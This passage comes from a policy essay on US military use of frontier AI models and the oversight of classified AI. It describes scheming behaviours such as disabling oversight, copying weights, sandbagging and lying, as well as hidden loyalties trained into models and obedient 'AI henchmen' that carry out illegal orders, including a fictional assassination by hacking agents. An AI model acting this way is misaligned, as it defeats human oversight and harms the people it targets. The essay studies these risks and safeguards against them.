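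Michael was also still negotiating with Anthropic. An assessor outside the talks might have reached the same conclusion, but would have had less of a stake in it.

Other agencies then carried out the president's order quickly. The District Court lists at least 13 that had acted by early March. On the Saturday, one day after the order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude. Department of Homeland Security leaders told staff to set up firewalls against Anthropic's tools. An internal State Department message gave the reason as "Per POTUS" (the president). Lin describes no official who refused or asked for more time, although some agencies took only temporary steps and others did nothing relevant.

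This is weak evidence of how staff would treat a sinister order, because switching off one brand of software harms nobody directly and most employees had no reason to think the order unlawful. Still, those agencies employ many thousands of people, and their number did not slow the order down. Technical problems caused the long delay at the Pentagon.

Much of the public opposition from people with national security experience came from those who had left government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials. Serving officials may have objected in private, but they had much more to lose by objecting publicly.

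The decision has also lasted. After a district judge ruled for Anthropic, Michael announced that the company "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The appeals court's ruling in September left the Pentagon's exclusion in force.

### An illustration with 200 analysts

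The exclusion involved taking a model away. The following hypothetical example, in which all the numbers are invented, illustrates how many people might be involved in giving a model a large and improper task.

If an agency wanted to read the private messages of 20,000 journalists, activists and local politicians and write a file on each of them, it could assign 200 analysts to write 100 files each. Or it could have AI agents do this work under four officials. One would give the order, one would arrange access to the messages, one would write the agents' instructions, and one would review the files.

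Any of the analysts could refuse, work slowly or go to a newspaper. Replacing 200 analysts with four officials would reduce the number of people who could do so by less than a factor of fifty, because the work also requires other people. Engineers have to connect the model to the messages, lawyers have to approve the access, cloud staff have to keep the servers running, and commanders have to act on the files. Most of these people, and the four officials, would be needed with human analysts too.

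| People involved | With analysts | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in charge | 4 | 4 |
| Analysts | 200 | 0 |
| Engineers | 6 | 6 |
| Lawyers | 3 | 3 |
| Cloud staff | 10 | 10 |
| Commanders | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 228 | 28 |

The number of people falls from 228 to 28, a factor of about eight rather than fifty, which is still a large change. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of going to the press, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, the chance of a leak is about 90% for 228 people, 25% for 28, and 4% for the four officials alone.

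The real gap could be wider. The ten cloud staff may see only that the servers are busy, and excluding them lowers the chance of a leak to about 17%. Finding 28 loyal people is also much easier than finding 228, so *p* would probably fall along with *n*. But an engineer who sees the whole system may understand its purpose better than an analyst who sees 100 files, and would have more to tell a reporter.

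One leak can expose an operation, but one refusal rarely stops it. If the agency needs at least 150 of its 200 analysts, 51 have to refuse before the work fails. With AI agents, any one of the four officials could halt the work for a while by refusing. Each remaining person therefore has more power to obstruct, but a determined superior has to replace only one person instead of dozens.

Agents would also leave less time for anyone to object. Analysts might need a year to write 20,000 files, and in that time some would change jobs, talk to friends or have second thoughts. If agents took a week, they could finish before a worried lawyer had found someone to tell.

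The model might refuse. But whereas 200 analysts would each judge the task separately, the agents could all be copies of one model with the same training, so most will probably refuse if the developer trained the model to refuse such work, and comply otherwise. An official could also divide the job so that each agent sees only a harmless-looking part. The developer's engineers can influence the outcome somewhat when they train the model, but they do this months earlier, without knowing what the task will be.

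### What AI changes below the top

Command over armed forces has always been narrow. One president commands the whole US military, and presidents could order improper surveillance long before language models existed. Counting the people at the top therefore shows very little about the effect of AI. But AI may change how many people below them have to cooperate before an order has any effect.

There is little evidence so far that AI has let the military do the same work with fewer people. The clearest example is the Pentagon team that used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress after losing staff, and that was ordinary office work. Maven could have reduced the number of people needed by speeding up targeting, but its number of users doubled between January and September. The military seems to have used AI mainly to do more.

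The effect should also vary with the kind of work. Reading messages, searching records, writing software and breaking into networks are all done on computers, so AI agents could take over much of the labour. Arresting people or holding a city still takes large numbers of soldiers or police, who can refuse. Autonomous weapons could eventually reduce that number too, so accuracy is not the only reason the dispute over them matters.

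Having few officials direct a system has some advantages. When five people make a decision, a court can find out who they were and what each did, as Lin did with the exclusion of Anthropic. In a programme with hundreds of staff, each can assume that someone else has checked whether the work is lawful. Small teams also keep legitimate secrets better, and the 28 people in the illustration could just as well be tracking a foreign spy network.

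When fewer people are involved in using a model, fewer have a chance to notice and object if officials abuse it. A low number is not evidence that officials are abusing the model or intend to. Involving more people does not guarantee that anyone will object, because they may obey, stay silent or never learn what their part of the work is for.

### What a better count would need

The totals that the Pentagon publishes for GenAI.mil measure adoption. To estimate how many people can direct a model, outsiders would need different figures:

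- how many people can send work to a model automatically on each network, and who gives them that access
- which offices approve the tasks that use the most computing power
- how many people have to approve a task before agents can search data about Americans, and whether one official can fill several of those roles
- who can change an agent's instructions or permissions once it is running
- who can read the logs, and whether the people who assign tasks can also delete the records
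- how many employees of the supplier and the cloud company can see what a task is for

Most of these could be published as totals or job titles without revealing an operation. The approval rule would be especially informative because it sets the smallest number of people who must knowingly take part. The Pentagon could test that number by having a team try to run a large, unauthorised but harmless task and recording who noticed, much as its red teams try to break into its networks.

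The figures would be hardest to get for special access programmes, the secret projects that are also due to receive frontier models. Publishing how many people work on one might itself reveal something about it. The Pentagon would probably give the number, at most, to the few members of Congress cleared to know about these programmes.

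## Who oversees classified use of AI

Some judges, inspectors general and members of Congress are allowed to see classified information, and part of their job is to check how agencies use their powers. But there is no public sign that any of them has examined what an agency asked a frontier model to do, whether with Claude Gov, Maven or Mythos.

To be effective, an overseer of classified AI must be told that a use exists, be able to read the model's logs, and have the power to stop a use that breaks the rules. Most of the American checks lack at least one of these.

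### The presidential memorandums of 2024 and 2026

President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, known as NSM-25, came with a framework for the agencies. The framework prohibited some uses, identified "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group in Washington. The prohibited uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

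The framework relied mainly on each agency's own officials to apply it. It was formally in force throughout the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but a president can revoke limits set by presidential memorandum at any time. On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

The new memorandum bars agencies from using AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which adds little to existing law. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting Americans' civil liberties, but does not list high-impact uses or give a role to Congress, the courts or inspectors general. EPIC says it pays "lip service" to rights. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) instead describes it as part of a "more cautious, custodial stance". Both descriptions fit, because the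 memorandum tightens control over models and their suppliers but loosens the limits on how agencies use those models.

The memorandum could even weaken the outside check that companies provide, because it requires officials to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the military depends on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. Officials must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to two of the president's aides. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the memorandum unless the unpublished part of its contract gives the Pentagon a say.

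The main general federal rules on AI do not apply to national security systems. These rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. NSPM-11 ordered a separate policy for national security systems by early September 2026, consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", and a classified annex. No such policy appears to be public. An intelligence agency that uses a model to help decide whom to watch may therefore have only secret rules to follow, even though published rules cover a health agency that uses the same model to help decide who gets a benefit.

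### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe how a weapon normally gets approval:

1. Before formal development, three officials have to approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
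2. Before the military deploys it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman have to approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
3. If there is an "urgent military need", any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the requirements.

All of the reviewers belong to the department whose weapons they review. One of them, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also negotiated with the AI companies. The reviewers can stop a weapon before anyone uses it, but at that stage they have designs and test results, not logs from real operations.

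The directive also requires less human involvement than officials sometimes suggest. A Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require manual control, as Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, explains. Under that standard, a person could assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

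The directive probably does not cover what ChatGPT and Grok do in Maven, because they help analysts find and compare targets, but a person orders the strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, and that the Pentagon would have to change its definitions to include it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends a smaller revision to tighten terms that people use inconsistently.

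Early in the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military facility. NOTUS reports that the strike drew attention to the military's use of AI in choosing targets. An investigator would need the logs to find out whether a model had repeated the error or could have detected it, but the approval process doesn't give anyone outside the Pentagon a right to them.

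NSPM-11 told the Pentagon to update the directive by early September and review it every year. No new version appears to be public. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But a reliable weapon can still be used in an unjustified strike. Horowitz also favoured a law to secure the human role in decisions about force.

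Outsiders have never been able to see how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review process. Congress gets more information, because the Pentagon must send its defence committees annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029 and brief them within 30 days of changing the directive. The defence law for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify them in writing within 30 days of a waiver and explain the reasons. The notice itself must be unclassified, so lawmakers could discuss at least part of it in public.

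### The surveillance court, inspectors general and the privacy board

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approves surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the United States. It also reviews the procedures for one large programme that targets foreigners abroad with the help of American companies, including the rules for searching the collected data for information about Americans. Those rules should apply whether an analyst or a model runs the search.

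The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can stop a practice. In 2009, after the government reported that the NSA had broken the rules for searching an archive of Americans' phone records, the court began requiring case-by-case approval for searches. But the judges relied on what the government told them, and if nobody mentions that a model now reads everything a search returns, they may not think to ask for its logs. Their authority also doesn't generally cover data that agencies buy from brokers, or much of the collection abroad under Executive Order 12333. For bought data, the sentence that OpenAI added to its contract in March may limit the Pentagon more than the court does.

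Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, have a legal right to their agency's records, which should include a model's logs, and can start an investigation without a complaint. They cannot order an agency to stop. The defense secretary can also block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general if it involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans, but must then tell Congress. Those subjects cover much of what the military would use a model for on a classified network. Inspectors general also lack secure tenure. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

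The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. It can read classified records but can only advise. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members. Even a full board would lack a clear mandate to examine military targeting or the NSA's use of Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks.

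The ordinary federal courts have done more in public than any of these bodies, but their two rulings on Anthropic concerned the government's treatment of a supplier. Neither court reviewed how the military had used Claude. A court can act only after someone sues, and people whose messages an agency has secretly used a model to read will rarely know they have grounds to sue.

### What Congress learns

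By law, the executive branch must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon and write the annual defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). These committees can all ask for logs and hold closed hearings, but to stop a use of AI they need Congress to pass a law or withhold money, and the president can veto either.

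Pete Hegseth's six identical letters to Congress about Anthropic showed that a required notice can contain very little. Members who ask for more may get nothing. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the plans for Directive 3000.09 and had no reply a week later, NOTUS reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July that Congress had received no details of the classified contracts. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that, by August, lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI while the White House worked out secret safety measures with companies.

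Individual members can complain, but they cannot compel an answer. A deadline in law gives them something firmer to insist on, and the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 contains several. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption. These four bear most directly on oversight:

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell the defence committees about each waiver of Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days of the waiver |
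| 1513 | Set security standards for AI contractors, covering insider threats and tampering with data | Progress report due June 2026 |
| 1533 | Develop a common way to assess AI models, then assess every major system | June 2027 and January 2028 |
| 1535 | Form a senior committee to plan for far more capable AI and report to Congress | Report due 31 January 2027 |

Section 6602 of the same law requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, transparency and accountability of its AI, among other things, according to Lawfare. The agency that uses the model also does the tracking.

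The assessments under section 1533 have a serious gap because they cover only "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year in the department. GenAI.mil and Maven easily qualify, but a model that 40 people use inside a secret programme does not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might be available only to a small number of users. Fewer people could notice misuse of those systems. Congress probably chose the threshold to keep the assessments manageable, but the number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do when AI agents do most of the work.

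The dates are also late, because the Pentagon will probably have replaced every model it uses today by January 2028. The Pentagon was due to set up the senior committee by 1 April, but by the end of June there was no public sign that it had. The committee has no budget or staff of its own. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on it.

The drafts for fiscal year 2027 go further. The Senate's version would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or using it to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The first two resemble prohibitions that disappeared with the 2024 framework, but a president would find these harder to remove because they would be law. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons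 to Congress and share details of its safety tests. A Senate panel has approved the rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The House draft would require procedures to identify the person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force that involves AI. That would make it harder for an officer to blame the software. The House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill text dated 8 December, combines the defence and intelligence authorisations. Congress has still to settle the final law, and neither chamber's limits bind anyone until a bill is enacted.

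### The checks compared

| Check | Can it see the model's logs? | Must it be told of a use? | Can it stop a use? | Known action in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 memorandum and framework | Only the agencies' own officials could | Only within the executive branch | It prohibited some uses until June 2026 | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | Reviewers work from designs and tests | Yes, for autonomous weapons | Yes, before deployment, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | None |
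| Surveillance court | It could ask for them in a matter before it | Only for surveillance within its authority | Yes, within that authority | None |
| Inspectors general | Yes, unless the defence secretary blocks the inquiry | No | No | None |
| Privacy board | Yes, for counterterrorism work | No | No | None |
| Congressional committees | They can ask for them | Yes, for intelligence activities and waivers | Only through legislation or funding | Letters, complaints and draft limits |
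| Ordinary federal courts | Only as evidence in a lawsuit | No | Yes, if someone can sue | Two rulings on the exclusion of Anthropic |

"None" means no public action. The surveillance court or an intelligence committee may have looked at one of these systems in secret, and the public would not necessarily know.

### The White House accord and its auditors

The newest check is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline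 for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place a month before the standards are.

These auditors are unlikely to see much of what happens on classified networks. Anthropic has never been able to read the Pentagon's prompts, so it has no records of them to show an auditor. OpenAI has some view of its classified deployment, but sharing that information with an auditor would require security clearances and the Pentagon's permission. Palantir, whose software connects the models to military data, is not among the six.

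An auditor could still check some things before delivery, such as who at a company can change a model's training and whether the version going to the Pentagon is the one the company tested. These checks would address the government's fear of a deliberately "poisoned" update better than assurances from the company's executives, but they would not show what officials did with the model afterwards.

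### Misbehaving models and misbehaving officials

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, recommends in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) that defence and intelligence agencies test the models themselves for "scheming". A model schemes when it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend and hides the fact. The paper lists eight behaviours to look for: disabling the system that oversees the model, copying its own weights elsewhere, underperforming on purpose, sabotaging a task, secretly reporting information to outsiders, cheating on a measure of success, gaining access to forbidden tools, and lying.

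No existing test can show that a model will always behave as intended, so Pistillo and Stix compare their tests to a background check, which looks for warning signs. Testing would begin in a controlled setting and move in stages to realistic ones, starting with unclassified information and tasks where little can go wrong. A model that did something worrying would return to the controlled setting. The agency would decide beforehand which results are acceptable. Pistillo and Stix suggest writing those criteria into prototype contracts, the kind the Pentagon signed with four companies in June and July 2025, so that a supplier gets the larger production contract only if its model passes.

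Apollo's later proposal, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), covers models already in use. It argues that agencies should treat a model on a classified network much as they treat an employee with a clearance, because both have authorised access to secrets and could do harm with it, deliberately or by mistake. Most government programmes against insider threats define an insider as a person, so they may not cover AI. The paper recommends that agencies monitor models continuously and withdraw a model's access when it behaves in ways that would disqualify it.

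Apollo develops such tests, so it has an interest in demand for them. Most of the evidence also comes from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not act the same way in real use. Even so, the proposals seem sensible for agents that can act without constant instructions. The government already monitors what people do on its classified networks, and it would be odd not to monitor agents that take over analysts' work.

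But these checks would not catch an official who misuses an obedient model. Suppose an official tells agents to write files on journalists who have criticised the government. If the agents do exactly that, they have not sabotaged anything, lied or exceeded their access, so a monitor that looks for disobedience would flag nothing. Somebody has to review separately whether the official should have given the instruction.

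The two aims can conflict. Secretly reporting information is one of Apollo's eight warning signs, with good reason, since a model that misunderstands what it reads could send secrets to a newspaper. But a human analyst who reported an illegal programme to an inspector general would be doing the right thing. If agencies select models that never report anything without their users' knowledge, people will have to do such reporting, and there may be fewer of them in the operation. Open refusal, however, is not on Apollo's list, so a model could pass these tests and still decline an order that it recognises as improper.

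Monitoring logs could help a security team find a rogue agent or an inspector general find an abusive official, since both would see the same prompts. But a security team that reports only to the official who gave the order is unlikely to be much of a check on that official. A U.S. Senate bill has a similar limitation. It would apparently require reports to the Pentagon of "unauthorized autonomous action" and deceptive behaviour, among other things. Those reports would help the department learn about faulty models but would not expose its own misuse of working ones.

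### Secrecy, speed and ways to check without losing either

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because an enemy who knew which model analysts relied on, and for what, could plant false information to distort its output or study a public version for weaknesses. The argument for speed is also partly about rivals. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be out of date within six months and that the military has to respond to whatever its adversaries bring to battle. In his January memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues quote it. Soldiers under attack can die if approval procedures keep a useful tool from them.

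Secrecy and speed are good reasons not to publish operational details or make a commander wait for a committee, but they are weaker reasons to keep out overseers who already have clearances. Surveillance judges and the intelligence committees have handled secrets for decades. An overseer who reads the records a week later does not delay the operation, although that may be too late to prevent the harm.

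Later review works only if the records are still intact. One well-known technique makes tampering evident by linking the entries in a log. For each new entry, a computer calculates a short fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint(*n*) = H(entry(*n*), fingerprint(*n* − 1))

H is a standard mathematical function whose output, the fingerprint, changes unpredictably if even one letter of the input changes. Changing an old entry therefore changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. If the agency sends an inspector general the newest fingerprint every day, it cannot rewrite last month's log without creating a mismatch with the fingerprints it has already sent. A fingerprint on its own reveals practically nothing about the operation, so the agency can share it without disclosing secrets.

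This would not help with work that the system never recorded. An official with a copy of the weights could run the model on a separate machine that keeps no log. Overseers could look for such copies by comparing the logs with the computing power an agency uses, since large tasks need a lot of computing power.

Nobody could read every entry, but sampling makes large abuses relatively easy to find. In the earlier illustration, agents wrote files on 20,000 people. If each file is one logged task and a reviewer reads a random one in every 10,000 tasks, the chance of seeing at least one of those files is about 86%. Sampling at that rate would almost certainly miss a single improper search. The reviewer also has to recognise that a file is improper, and a file on a journalist may look just like a file on a suspected spy. Overseers would therefore need to see the order behind a task and its legal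 justification as well as the prompts.

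## The arguments over state and company control

An overseer who can read every log still has to decide which orders were improper, and the people involved in these cases disagree about who should set that standard. Some fear that a government with exclusive access to powerful AI could use it to seize power at home. The Pentagon argues that elected officials, not suppliers, should control military tools. Other writers trust neither the government nor the companies and want to divide the power between them. One could also see the dispute as a matter of ordinary government purchasing.

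### The theory of AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They are writing about AI that is more broadly capable than people, not about the models that agencies have bought so far. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers to use force and officials to run the state afterwards, and enough refusals could defeat the attempt. They describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle:

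- Military or political leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The people who run an AI project train a hidden loyalty into a model. The model passes its security tests, goes into weapons or government systems, and later acts for the people who trained it.
- A few officials or executives get exclusive use of a model that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

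A coup can become possible even if nobody plans one at the start. An agency might replace staff with AI to save money, and a later leader might find few people left who could refuse an order. The danger of hidden loyalties comes mainly from companies, because they train the models. Government lawyers raised a version of this concern against Anthropic when they warned of a "poisoned" update.

Amodei makes a similar argument about governments in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He worries most about China's Communist Party and second most about democracies with advanced AI. Laws and norms normally keep a democracy's armed forces from turning on its citizens, but he thinks a government could get around those protections with AI tools because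 they take so few people to operate.

Amodei still wants democracies to have these tools, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have them. He argues that democracies should use AI for their defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He doubts that existing law is enough, and gives the example of a government that records every conversation held in public. This would probably be constitutional in the United States, and the government could use AI to infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings.

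He is less categorical about autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, which have legitimate uses in defence. His main fear is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such systems directly.

Amodei published the essay while he was negotiating with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it also supported his company's bargaining position. But he lists AI companies among the threats and writes that their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny.

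### The Pentagon's case for elected control

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's CTO, called Anthropic's limits on military use undemocratic and said the Pentagon would not let a company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Pete Hegseth wanted military AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On surveillance, the Pentagon answered that the country already has "a robust set of laws" (DefenseScoop).

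This argument has force because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view when it left it to the president and the defense secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology.

Michael also made the practical objection that neither a supplier nor its customer can foresee every situation in which the supplier's rule would be a mistake. He said in Pirate Wires that he told Anthropic, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department." Anthropic has called his account of having to phone for exceptions "patently false", and Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his version.

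His other worry was that a model might refuse a request in combat. Fortune (2026) quotes him recalling realising that a guardrail might activate during a future fight "and we left our people at risk". He raised this with Hegseth, along with the Pentagon's lack of an alternative supplier. A company cannot easily answer this objection by pointing to its good intentions, because a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed whatever its purpose.

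Grogan (2026), writing from outside the government, supports state control in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. He argues that the state is resuming its historic role as gatekeeper of strategic technology, as it has with every earlier civilian technology that changed the balance of state power. He thinks a government should want to hold a model's weights so that it does not depend on a supplier's policies, finances or security clearances. But he mostly explains why states take control of such technologies, which does not show that they use it well.

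The democratic argument for elected control is much weaker where Congress has not voted on the uses in dispute. No statute prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, so the main rule is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. Hegseth and Michael are appointees, and an "any lawful use" clause leaves them and their lawyers to decide many questions that no elected body has debated.

In defense of the Pentagon's position, its top technology official said, "You have to trust your military to do the right thing" (CBS News, *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*). That trust is reasonable partly because the military is made up of people who swear an oath to the Constitution and have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. If AI agents take over more of their work, the public will have to place more of its trust in the few people who command the agents.

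### Dividing control between the state and companies

In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He points out that companies have sometimes behaved like states, as the East India Company did. His proposals therefore restrict both governments and companies.

Under this proposal, the government could block a model if an independent assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks. This power would cover only hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up those dangers, and it would come with protections against political favouritism. In return, the law would ban fully autonomous weapons at home and stop agencies from buying personal data for bulk analysis. Companies would also divide power internally, for example through a body like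 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is independent and meant to hold the company to its mission.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together in a single project. He argues that this could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by large technology companies or by one country. Several governments would have people inside the project, so a faction in one of them would find it harder to act in secret. But a group that did capture the project would have no comparable rival.

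*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would make an AGI project run by the US government safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist. One reason a government might want such a project is to prevent the theft of model weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from well-resourced states without government help.

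Her most important safeguard is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval before training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. Both leaders and technical staff could call an emergency pause. Staff who disagreed with a decision could complain anonymously, through a representative, using a dissent channel that had to resolve the complaint.

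A board that Congress created would be harder to abolish than the limits in President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which his successor rescinded without Congress. But the president might still weaken it by removing its members, as happened to the privacy board. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to prepare for "internal power grabs", and assigns this to the division that tracks foreign rivals. That division would probably work for the project's leaders, even if they were the ones attempting the power grab.

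No such project exists, and the Pentagon has been adding suppliers in 2026 instead of merging them. Some of her safeguards would still be useful. For instance, an agency could offer an anonymous dissent channel to the engineers who connect a model to intercepted messages.

### The case that this is ordinary procurement

One view is that a government-specific model is just another adapted commercial product. Armed forces have always bought such products, and a company that sells the army a truck does not choose where soldiers drive it. The Pentagon buys from several suppliers to avoid depending on one, its office tools are sometimes worse than public ones, and its known head starts on new models have lasted weeks. Pentagon officials make parts of this argument when they talk about avoiding "vendor lock".

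Grogan argues that open-weight models have caught up with the best closed ones, so models are becoming commodities and the profits will go to companies that build products on top of them. If he is right, a supplier of models has little power over the state, and the state's models give it little that others cannot get. But the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones.

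Grogan also predicts a permanent split between military and public AI, with a classified track "developing capabilities the public ecosystem cannot see, measure, or govern". His paper therefore supports the claim that suppliers are interchangeable much better than the claim that there is nothing unusual to worry about.

The comparison with a truck is also limited, because an army with more trucks needs more drivers, while an AI agent can do the work of the person who would have used the tool. Purchasing rules mostly test whether a product works and is fairly priced, so they would not reveal that an office now needs far fewer people's consent to do something improper.

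### Whether AI removes the need for willing staff

The coup theory depends on AI replacing the people who might refuse to take part. There is little evidence of that so far, and taking over a country would still require soldiers and police.

Serious abuse can require much less. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. In one of its fictional examples, set in 2032, a president trailing in the polls secretly orders a team of military hacking agents to kill her opponent. The agents study his travel plans, take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, so no soldier or human hacker has to agree to the murder.

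*Law-Following AI* uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to whoever gives them orders and avoid breaking the law only when getting caught would hurt that person. A human official might refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, or might testify later in exchange for a lighter sentence, but an AI henchman has none of these motives.

The loss may be smaller than this comparison suggests, because human officials are less exposed to punishment than the law implies. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list legal immunity, government payment of officials' damages and the prospect of a pardon among the reasons. Conscience still restrains officials to some degree, and those who follow an order remember what they did.

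On this point, the coup theory is a reasonable forecast about AI agents, but it doesn't describe how agencies use AI now. The view that nothing unusual is happening is accurate for most current uses, but it becomes less convincing with each task an agency hands over completely to AI.

### Whether company limits check the state

Michael complained that Anthropic wanted to substitute its own judgement for the government's. A small group of unelected people did set the limits, but those limits only gave them the power to refuse certain uses of Claude. Anthropic could keep Claude out of a surveillance programme, but its two bans did not let it start one or give orders to soldiers. When a use needs the agreement of both the government and its supplier, either can stop it, so the arrangement restrains the state even though the supplier is unelected.

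Federal judges are unelected too and can stop the government, but they have to give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them. Nobody outside Anthropic can appeal its reading of its own usage policy. A company may also set its limits to suit its reputation or its investors, and Anthropic's surveillance ban protected only Americans.

Training a model gives a company a more dangerous kind of power than a contract does. A contract can let the company refuse certain uses, which could be a useful check on the government, but a hidden loyalty trained into the model would let the company act through the government's own systems. The government could inspect how the company trains its models while the company kept its right to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want both audits for hidden loyalties and more government oversight of AI projects.

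The Anthropic case suggests that a company's check on the state is weak in practice, because the Pentagon could replace Anthropic once it objected to the company's bans. The quick replacement is good evidence against the fear that an unelected company had taken over military policy, but it should worry anyone who was relying on the company to restrain the state.

### Whether several suppliers are a check

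Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This is a sensible defence against hidden loyalties, because a corrupted model would control only part of a system and another company's model might detect it.

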